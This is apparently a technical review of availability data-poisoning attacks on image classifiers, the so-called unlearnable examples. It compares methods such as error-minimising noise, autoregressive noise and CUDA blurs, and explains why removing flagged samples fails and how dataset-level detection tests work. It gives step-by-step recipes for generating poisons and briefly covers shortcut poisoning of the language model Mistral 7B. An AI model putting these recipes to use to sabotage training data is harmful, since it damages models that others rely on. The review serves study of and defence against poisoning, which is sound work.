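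The clearest difference between the two experiments is the number of steps. Huang and colleagues used 20 and Fowl and colleagues used 250. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, give this as the explanation. The measurements by Fowl and colleagues point the same way:

| Steps per image | Clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 |
|---|---|
| 1 (a simpler one-step attack) | 76.35% |
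| 50 | 16.53% |
| 100 | 9.87% |
| 250 | 6.25% |

An adversarial example meant to fool a trained model only has to cross the boundary into a wrong class, which takes few steps. Further steps make the surrogate more confident in the wrong class, and this added confidence seems to make the image effective as poisoned training data.

The table has no entry for 20 steps, however, and it would be surprising if accuracy fell from near normal at 20 steps to 17% at 50. Other differences may have contributed. Fowl and colleagues also flipped and shifted the images while computing the noise, so that it would survive the same changes during training, but this made little difference in a comparison with a related optimiser (6.17% with the flips and shifts, 6.96% without). They also selected one of their better runs. The number of steps is probably the main reason for the disagreement, but none of these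 works repeated the original experiment with only that number changed.

Huang and colleagues found class-wise adversarial noise effective. But accuracy reached 50% early in training before collapsing, so a victim who stopped training then could have kept a mediocre model.

### Patterns made without a deep surrogate

Minimising the loss and maximising it both produce data that ruins a model, which suggests that the change in loss is not what makes these attacks work. Yu and colleagues compared the perturbations from four such attacks and found that a very simple model could predict an image's class from its perturbation alone. If a perturbation only has to indicate the class, a poisoner can design one directly, without optimising the loss.

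The crudest design adds the same random noise to every image in a class, which lowers the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to about 10%. Random noise drawn separately for each image does almost no damage. The class-wise attack is fragile. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that when the total size of the perturbation was limited, the attack left a ResNet-18 at 18.45% accuracy but an EfficientNet, another image-recognition network, at 86.89%. Halving the size made it harmless to the ResNet-18 too. As with all class-wise noise, averaging also reveals the pattern. Better designs give each image its own perturbation while keeping something in common within a class.

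**Linearly separable patterns.** A set of points is linearly separable if flat boundaries can divide it into its classes. Yu and colleagues generate such points and turn them into images. For CIFAR-10, their algorithm works in a space of 25 dimensions:

1. Assign each class a different corner of a 25-dimensional cube.
2. For each image, draw a random point near the corner of its class, with a differently shaped cloud of points for every class.
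3. Enlarge each of the point's 25 numbers into a square of 8 by 8 pixels, arrange the squares in a grid, and crop it to the size of the image.
4. Scale the resulting pattern down and add it to the image.

The squares are necessary because victims usually shift and flip their training images at random. When Yu and colleagues generated a separate number for each pixel, accuracy stayed high because the shifts and flips destroyed the effect. With the squares, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.69% to 13.54% on CIFAR-10, and from 79.7% to 11.0% on 100 classes of ImageNet.

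The algorithm uses only the images' size, number and labels, not their pixels. It takes less than three seconds on one processor core, even for the ImageNet classes. On the same machine, generating error-minimising noise for those classes took more than 28,000 seconds with a graphics processor, and generating adversarial examples took more than 30,000.

**Autoregressive noise.** Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fill in a perturbation pixel by pixel, computing each value from its neighbours. They start with random numbers in the first two rows and columns. A window of 3 by 3 pixels then slides across the image, and the ninth value in the window is a weighted sum of the other eight:

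x₉ = β₁x₈ + β₂x₇ + … + β₈x₁.

Each class has its own weights β for each colour. The patterns for two frog images start from different random numbers and look unrelated, but they follow the same rule. A network can detect this rule with a filter that computes the weighted sum and subtracts the ninth value. The result is zero everywhere for a frog pattern and generally not zero for patterns from other classes. Image-recognition networks learn filters of this kind in their first layers. The poisoner draws the weights at random, scales them to add up to one, and rejects any set whose filter responds too weakly to the patterns of classes that already have weights.

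The budget here instead limits the perturbation's total length (the square root of the sum of all the squared changes) to 1, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, this allows a typical change of about 4.6 steps out of 255, though single values may change by more than 8 steps.

Under this budget, a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.62% to 11.75%. With noise half as large, it fell to 14.28%. The same sets of weights also reduced accuracy to 6.77% on street-view house numbers and 11.65% on the larger photographs of STL-10, two other datasets with ten classes. Vision transformers resisted the other attacks somewhat better. One kept about 41% accuracy with either error-minimising or error-maximising noise, but only 19.66% with autoregressive noise. This surprised Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, because they had designed the noise around the sliding filters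 that a transformer mostly lacks.

*CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023) gives each class of images its own blur, rather than adding anything to the images. For each class, the algorithm uses a secret random seed to generate a small square grid of weights. One weight, at a random position, is 1, and the rest lie between 0 and 0.3. The algorithm replaces every pixel with a weighted sum of its surroundings, then rescales the image to the normal range of brightness. Training a ResNet-18 on the blurred images reduced its accuracy on clean images from 94.66% to 18.48% for CIFAR-10, and from 80.66% to 8.96% for 100 classes of ImageNet. Blurring all of CIFAR-10 took 10.8 seconds. The owner has to delete the originals afterwards, because a victim who obtained them could work out the blur.

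Sadasivan and colleagues gave CUDA no perturbation budget so that its changes would be too large for adversarial training to cancel, but this means its results can't be compared with those for invisible noise. When Liu and colleagues restricted the changes to the usual budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained on the blurred images still reached 87.45% accuracy, close to the 91.45% for clean data. Most of CUDA's strength therefore comes from changes larger than that budget allows.

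**A linear classifier as the surrogate.** The method that Liu and colleagues published in January 2026 does use a surrogate, but the simplest one possible. A linear classifier f gives each class a score that is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so for CIFAR-10 it has only 30,720 weights. They train it on the clean images, freeze it, and then look for the perturbation δ that minimises

0.9 · L(f(δ), y) + 0.1 · D(f(x − δ), uniform).

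The first term is small if the classifier can predict the correct label from the perturbation alone. D measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from 10% for every class, so the second term is small if the picture without the perturbation contains nothing the classifier can use to predict the label. The poisoner publishes x − δ. Subtracting δ removes much of what a linear model could have learned from the picture and leaves a reversed copy of δ in its place. The reversal doesn't weaken the attack, because a network can associate the reversed pattern with the label just as easily.

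A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 92.11% to 12.77% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.00% to 2.26% on 100 classes of ImageNet, with perturbations that changed no colour value by more than 8/255. The perturbations also worked on four other deep networks, even though these have very little in common with a linear classifier.

### What the attacks cost and how they compare

The published results come from different victim models, budgets and training schedules. Liu and colleagues reran most of the attacks on CIFAR-10 with a single training procedure for the ResNet-18 victim, which reached 91.45% accuracy on clean data. They kept the original budgets except for CUDA.

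| Attack | What the poisoner needs besides the labels | Time to perturb CIFAR-10 | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | The images and a network that trains alongside | 1,650 s | 24.82% |
| Class-targeted adversarial examples | A network already trained on clean images | 40,140 s | 19.11% |
| Linearly separable patterns | The size of the images | 2.5 s | 23.92% |
| Autoregressive noise | The size of the images | 15,230 s | 17.57% |
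| CUDA, limited to 8/255 | The images and a secret seed | 9.1 s | 87.45% |
| Linear classifier | The images and a linear classifier trained on them | 40.5 s | 12.87% |

Liu and colleagues are comparing their own method with its competitors here, and theirs is not clearly the best. Self-ensemble protection, a variant of adversarial poisoning that combines several stages of the surrogate's training, reduced accuracy to 8.94%, but took more than seven hours. All the older attacks in the table were somewhat weaker than in their original papers. Class-targeted adversarial examples, for instance, left 19.11% accuracy instead of 7.25%. The accuracies are still far below normal, but differences of ten points between attacks may be due more to how the victim model was trained than to the attacks.

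The times vary even more. Sadasivan and colleagues generated adversarial examples for CIFAR-10 in half an hour, Yu and colleagues in a little over an hour, and Liu and colleagues in eleven hours. The inventors of autoregressive noise say it takes little computation because it needs neither a surrogate nor a graphics processor, but it took over four hours in the comparison. This is probably because each value depends on the ones before it, so a simple program has to compute them one after another. For the other methods, the measurements are roughly consistent. Ready-made patterns take seconds, and attacks that rely on a deep surrogate take between about twenty minutes and half a day.

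Attacks built with deep surrogates can also work against contrastive learning, in which a network first learns without labels to recognise two altered versions of a picture as the same picture. The table doesn't show this because the victim trains with labels in all these experiments. Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, trained a ResNet-18 with contrastive learning and reached 91.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10. Accuracy was still 90.6% with linearly separable patterns, 89.0% with error-minimising noise and 88.8% with autoregressive noise, but adversarial examples reduced it to 41.5% (untargeted) and 48.4% (class-targeted).

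## Why does a model learn the perturbation instead of the picture?

A poisoned photograph of a frog still shows a frog, so a network can predict the label from either the picture or the perturbation. It usually relies on the perturbation. Liu and colleagues tested this by swapping perturbations between images. They might add a truck's perturbation to a picture of a frog and check whether a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned data classified the result as a truck. The prediction matched the perturbation 99.52% of the time for autoregressive noise, 96.60% for their own linear-classifier attack and about 94% for linearly separable patterns. It matched only 17.71% of the time for robust error-minimising noise, a variant computed with an adversarially trained surrogate. The effect of that noise apparently depends on the picture it was computed for.

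A victim who tests the model on images poisoned in the same way as the training set may not notice that anything is wrong. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) trained networks on five kinds of poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was at least 99.98% on other images poisoned the same way, but between 10% and 15% on clean images. Accuracy on the poisoned images stayed above 90% even when they moved every colour value up or down by half the full range, which makes clean pictures much harder to learn from.

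### Perturbations as shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that makes the training labels easy to predict but is absent or misleading in normal data. Shortcuts can occur without a poisoner. If most of the cows in a training set stand on grass, a network may learn to recognise the grass and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Yu and colleagues argue that availability attacks work by adding artificial shortcuts.

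For their main evidence, Yu and colleagues gave each perturbation the label of its image and trained a linear classifier on the perturbations alone. It fitted 100% of the perturbations from DeepConfuse, neural tangent attacks, error-minimising noise and class-targeted adversarial examples, and 91.5% of those from untargeted adversarial examples. The same kind of classifier reached only 49.9% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. They suspected that the surrogate models might be the cause of this separability, because the usual ReLU units make such models piecewise linear. But when they replaced these with smooth units, a linear classifier could still separate the perturbations almost perfectly.

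It may seem surprising that a change too small to see could outweigh the picture. The reason is that the change is spread over thousands of values. Take two classes of CIFAR-10 images. The poisoner draws a random pattern that moves each of the 3,072 colour values up or down by 8/255, adds it to every image in one class, and subtracts it from every image in the other. The length of the pattern is

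√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74,

so the centres of the two classes move apart by twice that, about 3.48. Suppose that the pictures themselves vary like independent noise, with a standard deviation of 0.25 for each value. In any single value, the classes then lie only 2 × 8/255 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 0.25 standard deviations apart, and guessing the class from that value would be right about 55% of the time. Along the direction of the pattern, the noise still has a standard deviation of 0.25, because independent ups and downs largely cancel, but the classes are 3.48 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 14 standard deviations apart. A boundary halfway between them would misclassify about two images in a trillion.

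Real pixels are correlated. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and whole photographs are bright or dark, so how well a perturbation separates the classes depends on its pattern. In the extreme case where all the values in an image rise and fall together, a pattern that brightens one class and darkens the other would separate them by only 0.25 standard deviations, no better than a single pixel. A pattern that randomly raises some values and lowers others avoids this problem, because changes in overall brightness mostly cancel out. Averaged over all such patterns, the spread of the pictures along the pattern is the same as for independent pixels.

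The calculation also leaves out the other eight classes and the random shifts and flips that victims apply during training. It shows that a good boundary exists, but not that training will find it.

Zhu, Yu and Gao tested the idea on real photographs from ten classes. They gave each class its own random pattern of ±8/255. To classify an image, they multiplied it value by value with each pattern, added up the products, and chose the class whose pattern gave the largest total. This rule needs no training, and it classified 49,963 of the 50,000 poisoned images correctly.

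They also proved that a dataset poisoned this way is linearly separable with a probability of at least

1 − NC(2e^(−dε²/18) + e^(−d/32)),

where N is the number of images, C the number of classes, d the number of values per image and ε the budget. For CIFAR-10 this comes to about −845,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing there. It would start to apply to a set of 50,000 images in ten classes if each image had roughly 250,000 values, or about 290 by 290 pixels. For CIFAR-10, the evidence is the experiment.

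If a shortcut exists, training plausibly favours it because each step adds up the gradients from many images. A pattern shared by every frog image pushes the parameters in the same direction each time, whereas the frogs differ in colour, pose and background, so their contributions partly cancel. Once the network has fitted the patterns, its loss is close to zero and little gradient remains for learning about frogs.

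### Where the shortcut account falls short

Autoregressive noise doesn't fit the claim that the perturbations are linearly separable. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) repeated the test by Yu and colleagues on newer attacks. A linear classifier fitted only 39.58% of the autoregressive perturbations, compared with 53.88% of clean pictures, yet the noise still reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.77%. A small network with two convolutional layers can separate the perturbations, so Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that "simple" may describe them better than "linearly separable".

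Which perturbations count as simple depends on the network. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), autoregressive noise did not lower the accuracy of a two-layer network without sliding filters, which reached 56.75%, compared with 56.15% on clean data. This makes sense because the noise was designed around sliding filters. Adversarial examples barely lowered the network's accuracy (55.78%), but error-minimising noise lowered it to 32.50%.

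A network also never sees a perturbation on its own. Zhu, Miao and colleagues trained linear classifiers both on the perturbations and on the complete poisoned images, without shifts or flips:

| Attack | Perturbations fitted | Poisoned images fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 99.32% | 99.37% |
| Neural tangent attacks | 99.94% | 95.02% |
| Adversarial examples | 86.53% | 56.96% |
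| Autoregressive noise | 42.09% | 48.13% |
| None (clean images) | – | 47.99% |

Adversarial perturbations are fairly easy to separate by themselves, but much harder for a linear model to detect once they are mixed with a picture. They are therefore not a strong example of a linear shortcut, even though they lower accuracy the most in the original experiments.

Networks learn the shortcut first with only some attacks. Liu and colleagues trained networks on poisoned data and compared the average gradient from batches of clean images with the gradient from their poisoned versions. A similarity of 1 means the two gradients push the parameters in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. With error-minimising noise, the similarity fell from 0.65 before training to −0.12 in the first pass through the data. It stayed above 0.9 for three passes with class-targeted adversarial examples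 and for four with autoregressive noise. During those passes, the network was learning roughly what it would have learned from the clean images, and it came to depend on the perturbations later.

Liu and colleagues propose that poisoned data makes a deep network behave more like a linear model, which can't represent complicated features. One-step adversarial attacks work well on models that are close to linear, so they took a larger loss of accuracy under such an attack as a sign of linearity. With half the training images poisoned, a change of 1/255 per colour value lowered accuracy by 10 to 25 percentage points more than it did for networks trained only on clean images, for all eight kinds of poison. But the shortcut account would also explain this result, because a network that relies on faint patterns would be sensitive to faint changes whether or not it was more linear.

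### Real features with the wrong label

Fowl and colleagues explain their adversarial poisons differently. An image altered so that a surrogate model classifies it as a frog contains features that help to recognise real frogs, although people can't see them. If the image shows a cat and keeps the label "cat", a network trained on it learns to associate those features with the label "cat", so it classifies clean images of frogs as cats.

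The victim networks learn easily from this data. A ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of the poisoned training images correctly but only 6.16% of the clean originals, even though the two look the same to a person. At least for this attack, the result contradicts the idea behind error-minimising noise, which is that the poisoned images leave the network little to learn.

The errors also match the prediction. When Fowl and colleagues assigned each class a target, the trained networks confused exactly the classes the poisoner had paired. This explains how accuracy can fall below the 10% expected from guessing. A network that relies on a pattern missing from the test images should do about as well as guessing, but one that has learned to label frog features "cat" will consistently misclassify frogs.

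Their most direct test was to change the labels. They kept the poisoned images as they were and replaced each label with the class that the surrogate assigned to the altered image. A cat that the surrogate classified as a frog was labelled "frog", which looks like a mistake to a person. Training on these labels raised accuracy on clean test images from 6.25% to 75.69%. If the perturbations had been arbitrary patterns, the network could not have learned much about real photographs from the new labels.

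To test whether the surrogate's labels could carry information about how it divides up images, even if the images contained nothing useful, Fowl and colleagues had the CIFAR-10 surrogate label pictures of house numbers and trained a network on those. That network did not come close to the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the useful information must be at least partly in the poisoned images.

A victim can't use relabelling as a defence, because it requires the poisoner's surrogate, which was trained on the clean data. Mislabelled features also do not explain every attack. Random class-wise noise and autoregressive noise are not derived from photographs, so they contain no class features to mislabel, yet they also reduce accuracy to little more than 10%. An artificial shortcut explains those attacks better.

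### What the network still learns about the pictures

A network with low accuracy may still have learned something about the pictures. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took networks trained on poisoned data and replaced only the final layer, which turns features into class scores, keeping the rest fixed. They trained the new layer on 5,000 clean images, a tenth of CIFAR-10. It can only reweight features the network already computes, so high accuracy afterwards means useful features were present.

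| Training data | Accuracy before | Best accuracy after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Class-targeted adversarial examples | 7.96% | 69.99% |
| Random class-wise noise | 10.03% | 66.79% |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.77% | 58.73% |
| Neural tangent attacks | 40.78% | 57.12% |
| Linearly separable patterns | 25.75% | 43.31% |
| Error-minimising noise, sample-wise | 24.56% | 39.56% |
| Error-minimising noise, class-wise | 14.49% | 34.09% |
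| None (untrained network) | – | 35.97% |

The untrained network shows how accurate the new layer can be with random features. Compared with that baseline, a network trained on adversarial examples still has many useful features, as the wrong-feature account predicts. The new layer connects these features to the right labels. They improved throughout training, while the network's accuracy on clean images stayed low.

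With random class-wise noise and autoregressive noise, the network learned its best features in the first few passes through the data, and further training damaged them. The table gives the best result from any point in training, so it overstates the quality of the features in a finished network. The early peak with autoregressive noise agrees with the gradient measurements by Liu and colleagues. Error-minimising noise comes closest to preventing any learning, and its class-wise form left features slightly worse than random ones.

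Sandoval-Segura and colleagues see this as a warning for people who poison their photographs for privacy, because a model with low accuracy may still contain information about them. Reweighting is less impressive as a way to obtain a good classifier, because Fowl and colleagues reached 82.30% accuracy by training a network from scratch on only a clean tenth of CIFAR-10.

### Mutual information

Zhu, Miao and colleagues look for a single quantity that explains all these attacks, whatever their design. They propose mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable tells you about another. For variables A and B it is

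I(A, B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))],

summed over all pairs of values, or integrated if the values are continuous. Two coins tossed separately have a mutual information of zero. If the second coin always lands the same way as the first, it is log 2, or about 0.69.

Here A is the set of internal features a network computes from a clean picture, and B is the set it computes from the poisoned version. The more information A and B share, the more of what the network learned about poisoned frogs should carry over to clean ones.

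Mutual information is hard to estimate for hundreds of features at once, so Zhu, Miao and colleagues projected the features onto one random direction at a time and averaged the results over 2,000 projections. For a ResNet-18, the estimate was 0.712 with clean training data and 0.675 with random noise. It was lower for every effective attack, including error-minimising noise (0.640), adversarial examples (0.587) and autoregressive noise (0.562). Three other estimators gave different values but the same general trend. The main attraction of this account is that autoregressive noise fits the pattern, even though it is an exception to linear separability.

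They report a rank correlation of 0.78 between the fall in mutual information and the loss of accuracy, where 1 means both put the perturbations in the same order. For linear separability, the correlation was only 0.03 using the perturbations and 0.28 using the poisoned images. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the calculation for mutual information includes harmless random noise, which the other two leave out. Without the noise, the published figures give a correlation of 0.70, and without their own attack as well, 0.57. Ranking also puts linear separability at a disadvantage, because most of the attacks score so close to 100% that their order means little.

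The account predicts that deeper networks should suffer more, because small differences between inputs can grow from layer to layer. The results for error-minimising noise agree with this:

| Network | Accuracy, clean training data | Accuracy, poisoned training data | Fall in mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 39.13% | 32.09% | 0.037 |
| Two layers | 56.15% | 32.50% | 0.045 |
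| Three layers | 62.41% | 29.63% | 0.048 |
| LeNet-5 | 80.68% | 26.30% | 0.058 |
| VGG-11 | 91.44% | 26.34% | 0.072 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.45% | 24.17% | 0.072 |

Deeper networks lose more accuracy to poisoning mostly because their clean accuracy is higher. Their accuracy after poisoning is only a few points lower than that of shallower networks.

Zhu, Miao and colleagues also cite the first row as evidence against the shortcut account. If the poison were only a linear shortcut, they argue, a linear classifier should learn it too, but it loses only seven points. Their argument is weakened by the random shifts and flips they applied to the training images, which Zhu, Yu and Gao found easily destroy linear separability. The linear classifier may have lost so little because it could no longer detect the shortcut, while a deeper network still could.

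The theory behind the account is also limited. Under several assumptions about how the features are distributed, Zhu, Miao and colleagues prove an upper bound on a network's error on clean data that rises as mutual information falls. A higher upper bound doesn't show that the network makes more errors. With ten equally common classes, the bound is above 100% error unless mutual information exceeds about 2. The estimates are all below 0.76, although projecting the features can make them too low.

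Better evidence comes from lowering mutual information on purpose. Adding a term for this to error-minimising noise reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 24.17% to 15.62%, and an attack designed around the idea reduced it to 9.95%.

Adversarial training is the hardest case for the mutual information account. Error-minimising noise lowered mutual information by 0.073 under adversarial training and 0.072 under ordinary training, but accuracy fell by 0.53 points under adversarial training and 70.28 points under ordinary training. Random noise also lowers mutual information, and does so more under adversarial training, so some of the fall is not specific to the attack. After subtracting the effect of random noise, the reduction under adversarial training is still about 60% of that under ordinary training, while the accuracy loss is less than a hundredth as large. A fall in mutual information therefore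 can't be enough, by itself, to make a network fail on clean images.

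## Why does removing flagged samples not restore the model?

Deleting a mislabelled image of a seven loses no useful training data, because the wrong label had already made the image useless. A picture of a frog with an invisible perturbation has the right label and still contains most of what a network could learn from it about frogs, so deleting it discards that information along with the perturbation. This loss matters little if the poisoner changed only a few samples, because the victim has plenty of other frog pictures, but if the poisoner changed every sample, the victim has no clean ones to use instead.

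### A perfect detector leaves nothing

After a whole-dataset attack on CIFAR-10, a detector that makes no mistakes would flag all 50,000 training images. Removing them leaves nothing to train on, so the network keeps its random starting parameters and gets about 10% accuracy, no better than most poisoned networks.

The same thing can happen within a single class. Huang and colleagues perturbed only the birds in CIFAR-10, a tenth of the training set. With class-wise noise, the trained ResNet-18 misclassified almost all the clean test images of birds, while the noise had little effect on the other nine classes. A perfect detector would flag all 5,000 birds, and a network trained on the remaining images could not learn to recognize birds. Whether removal can help with birds depends on the poison ratio within that class, which is 100%, rather than the 10% ratio for the whole dataset.

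### An imperfect detector leaves a smaller poisoned set

If 500 of 50,000 training images are poisoned and a detector catches 90% of them, removing the flagged images lowers the poison ratio almost tenfold. If all 50,000 are poisoned, removing 90% leaves 5,000 images, and the poison ratio is still 100%. Every flagged image is then poisoned, so even a detector that picked images at random would have perfect precision.

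Removing flagged samples fails mainly because the remaining images still contain the shortcut. The smaller dataset matters less, since 5,000 clean images are enough for about 82% accuracy. A linear boundary that separates the classes in the full poisoned set also separates them in any subset, so deleting images can't remove a linear shortcut. Zhu, Yu and Gao tested a simple rule on random class-wise patterns, and it failed on only 37 images. A filter would therefore have to delete nearly the whole dataset to leave only images on which that shortcut fails.

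Huang and colleagues came close to testing this directly when they trained a ResNet-18 on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images with error-minimising noise and no clean images. The network failed to learn anything useful for clean test images, with either sample-wise or class-wise noise.

However, deleting a large part of a fully poisoned dataset might sometimes weaken the attack, even though the poison ratio doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of ImageNet data with class-wise noise and concluded that error-minimising noise needs enough perturbed images to work. With a fifth of the images from 100 classes, all perturbed, a ResNet-18 reached 47.26% accuracy, compared with 63.42% for clean data. Huang and colleagues had measured 2.70% using all the images from 100 classes. The two studies trained their networks differently, so the size of the set may not explain the whole gap. Deletion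 would also not be a reliable remedy, because another kind of class-wise noise in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, called provably unlearnable examples, still reduced accuracy to 14.52% with a fifth of the images.

### Outlier detectors have nothing to compare with

Cinà and colleagues define an indiscriminate attack as manipulating a fraction of the training data. Outlier detectors suit such attacks because they can learn what is normal from the clean majority. In a whole-dataset attack, the poisoned samples are the majority, so the detector learns to treat them as normal.

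With class-wise noise, it is easy to calculate what happens. The sphere defence scores a sample x by its distance from the class centre μ. If the poisoner adds the same pattern v to every image in the class, the centre moves by v as well, and the new score is

‖(x + v) − (μ + v)‖ = ‖x − μ‖.

If every frog image gets the same perturbation, a detector that scores each image by its distance from the other frogs gives it the same score as before the attack. The detector deletes the same odd-looking frogs it would have deleted from clean data, and the remaining images still carry the perturbation. Spectral signatures have a similar weakness, because subtracting the class average removes anything that all the images in a class share. Sample-wise noise differs between images, so subtracting the average doesn't fully remove it, but the detector still has no unperturbed frogs to compare with.

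A victim with some trusted clean images could use them as the standard instead. The detector might then recognise the poison, but like a perfect detector it would flag every sample, so removing the flagged samples would remove the whole training set.

In *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested the detector Deep k-NN on mixtures of clean and poisoned images. Deep k-NN compares the internal features of neighbouring images and was designed for other poisoning attacks. They ran it on 11 combinations of attack and dataset at each of four poison ratios. With 80% of the images poisoned, labelling every image poisoned would be right 80% of the time, and Deep k-NN beat that in only one of the 11 tests, with 80.4%. With 40% or 60% poisoned, giving every image the same label would be right at most 60% of the time, and Deep k-NN beat that in 8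 of the 11 tests at each ratio.

This only partly fits the idea that outlier detection fails when most samples are poisoned. Deep k-NN also did badly when only 20% of the images were poisoned, and calling every image clean would have been more accurate in all 11 tests. It seems to work well only on a fairly even mixture of clean and poisoned images, which a whole-dataset attack doesn't provide.

### Deleting the samples with the highest loss

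A loss filter flags a mislabelled digit because the model's loss on it is high. Many whole-dataset attacks instead make the images easier to fit, which lowers their loss.

To compare how quickly a network learns poisoned and clean images, Yu, Zheng and colleagues mixed the two in equal numbers, trained a network on half of the mixture and tested it on the other half. With error-minimising noise, accuracy on the unseen poisoned images came close to 100% within a few passes through the data, while accuracy on the clean ones rose much more slowly. They saw the same pattern with one-pixel shortcuts, an attack that changes a single pixel in each image.

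A loss filter applied at that point would delete clean images first. Suppose 25,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned, and the victim deletes the 10,000 with the highest loss. If all of these are clean, the poisoned share rises from 50% to 62.5%. In a fully poisoned set the share can't rise, but the filter would tend to delete the images with the least effective perturbations, where the network still has to learn something from the picture.

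This is an inference from the speed of learning, as Yu, Zheng and colleagues did not test a loss filter. It may not hold for class-targeted adversarial examples and autoregressive noise, which networks learn more slowly, so early in training the poisoned samples might have neither higher nor lower loss than clean ones. A victim could instead delete the samples with the lowest loss. That makes sense when clean images are mixed with images carrying error-minimising noise, but in a fully poisoned set it only changes which poisoned images remain.

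### What "data filtering" means

In their conclusion, Huang and colleagues call their noise resistant to common "data filtering" methods. This sounds as if they had deleted suspicious samples and found that it didn't help. In fact, they altered the images and kept all of them. They used four kinds of augmentation, which means changing the training images at random while the network trains:

| Augmentation | What it does | Accuracy, sample-wise noise | Accuracy, class-wise noise |
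|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | Blanks out a square | 19.30% | 14.62% |
| Mixup | Blends two images and their labels | 58.51% | 17.63% |
| CutMix | Mixes images within a region | 22.40% | 16.19% |
| Fast AutoAugment | Changes contrast, brightness and sharpness, and rotates | 42.70% | 22.89% |

A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images reached 94.95% accuracy. The class-wise noise resisted data augmentation, but the sample-wise noise was less resistant than Huang and colleagues claimed, since Mixup brought accuracy back to almost 60%. They also tried adversarial training, which worked better than any of the augmentations. They did not test a detector that deletes flagged samples, so their claim of resistance is not evidence about sample removal.

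### Unlearning a poisoned class

Machine unlearning can at best produce the model that would result from retraining without the poisoned samples. If the whole dataset is poisoned, that model is an untrained network, so unlearning can't repair the attack any better than deleting the samples can.

Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning on partly poisoned data. They added sample-wise error-minimising noise to the first four classes of CIFAR-10 (planes, cars, birds and cats) and left the other six clean. The trained ResNet-18 correctly classified 100% of the poisoned training images of planes but only 9.9% of clean test images of them. They then retrained it without the planes. Accuracy on clean test images of planes fell to 0%, while accuracy on ships and trucks stayed at about 97%. The results for cars, birds and cats were similar, with clean test accuracies between 0.2% and 5.3% before retraining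 and 0% after.

Zhang and colleagues count this as a success because they take the side of a data owner who wants the model to forget. For a victim who wants to recognise planes, the model was already nearly useless and is now completely useless. The model was fully retrained, so the failure isn't due to a poor approximation of retraining.

They compared retraining with three approximate methods: gradient ascent, further training on the remaining data, and influence functions. With gradient ascent and influence functions, poisoned classes tended to be harder to erase than clean ones. A mild correction based on influence functions brought accuracy on each of four clean classes to almost zero. Among the poisoned classes, it worked on birds, but the network still recognised 39% of planes, 86% of cars and 98% of cats. A stronger correction erased the poisoned classes too, but did more damage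 to the rest of the model.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 90% of each class and left 10% clean. They removed the poisoned images of one class at a time and retrained. The network had 74.59% accuracy on clean test images before removal, and between 72.26% and 74.59% afterwards. With three other kinds of perturbation, accuracy changed by between −2.1 and +1.6 percentage points. Each removal covered only 9% of the training set, so a large gain was unlikely. Still, removing exactly the images known to be poisoned made almost no difference, because the network had already been learning mainly from the clean images.

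The pattern isn't limited to pictures. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, on texts altered by RegText, a method that plants shortcuts in writing. They then removed one of three classification tasks at a time:

| Task | Clean training texts | Altered texts | Retrained without the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.20% | 78.80% | 69.30% |
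| 2 | 99.20% | 87.60% | 88.00% |
| 3 | 93.89% | 76.08% | 66.07% |

Retraining without the altered texts lowered accuracy by about ten points on two tasks and barely changed it on the other, so the altered texts were evidently still useful to the model. On task 3, the approximate unlearning methods raised accuracy to between 79.58% and 80.68%, recovering at most about a quarter of the lost accuracy. This is the opposite of what unlearning is supposed to do.

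### Deciding whether a dataset is poisoned

Detection is more useful when the victim tests the dataset as a whole. Zhu, Yu and Gao developed two such tests, both of which rely on shortcuts being unusually easy to learn.

In one test, the victim trains a linear classifier or a two-layer network and measures its accuracy on the training images. Clean photographs are too complicated for such a simple network to fit well, so if its accuracy exceeds 70%, the victim concludes that the dataset is poisoned. Zhu, Yu and Gao found that a three-layer network fits clean photographs too well for the test to work.

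The other test takes more steps:

1. Split the dataset at random into a training part and a validation part.
2. Add half the full colour range to every value in the training part, or subtract it.
3. Train a ResNet-18 on the shifted images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the validation part, which keeps its original colours, and conclude that the dataset is poisoned if this is above 70%.

The test works because perturbations survive this shift much better than ordinary pictures do. Zhu, Yu and Gao applied both tests to six kinds of poison, including random class-wise noise, error-minimising noise and adversarial examples. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet:

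| Test | Data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Clean | 46.53% | 31.71% | 49.38% |
| | Poisoned | 78.49–100% | 37.41–99.96% | 63.89–100% |
| Two-layer network | Clean | 57.33% | 26.52% | 7.24% |
| | Poisoned | 97.52–99.98% | 83.34–89.94% | 97.21–98.75% |
| Colours shifted down | Clean | 49.08% | 42.15% | 30.63% |
| | Poisoned | 97.85–100% | 97.56–100% | 94.36–100% |
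| Colours shifted up | Clean | 42.12% | 29.02% | 20.28% |
| | Poisoned | 99.20–100% | 76.00–100% | 68.59–100% |

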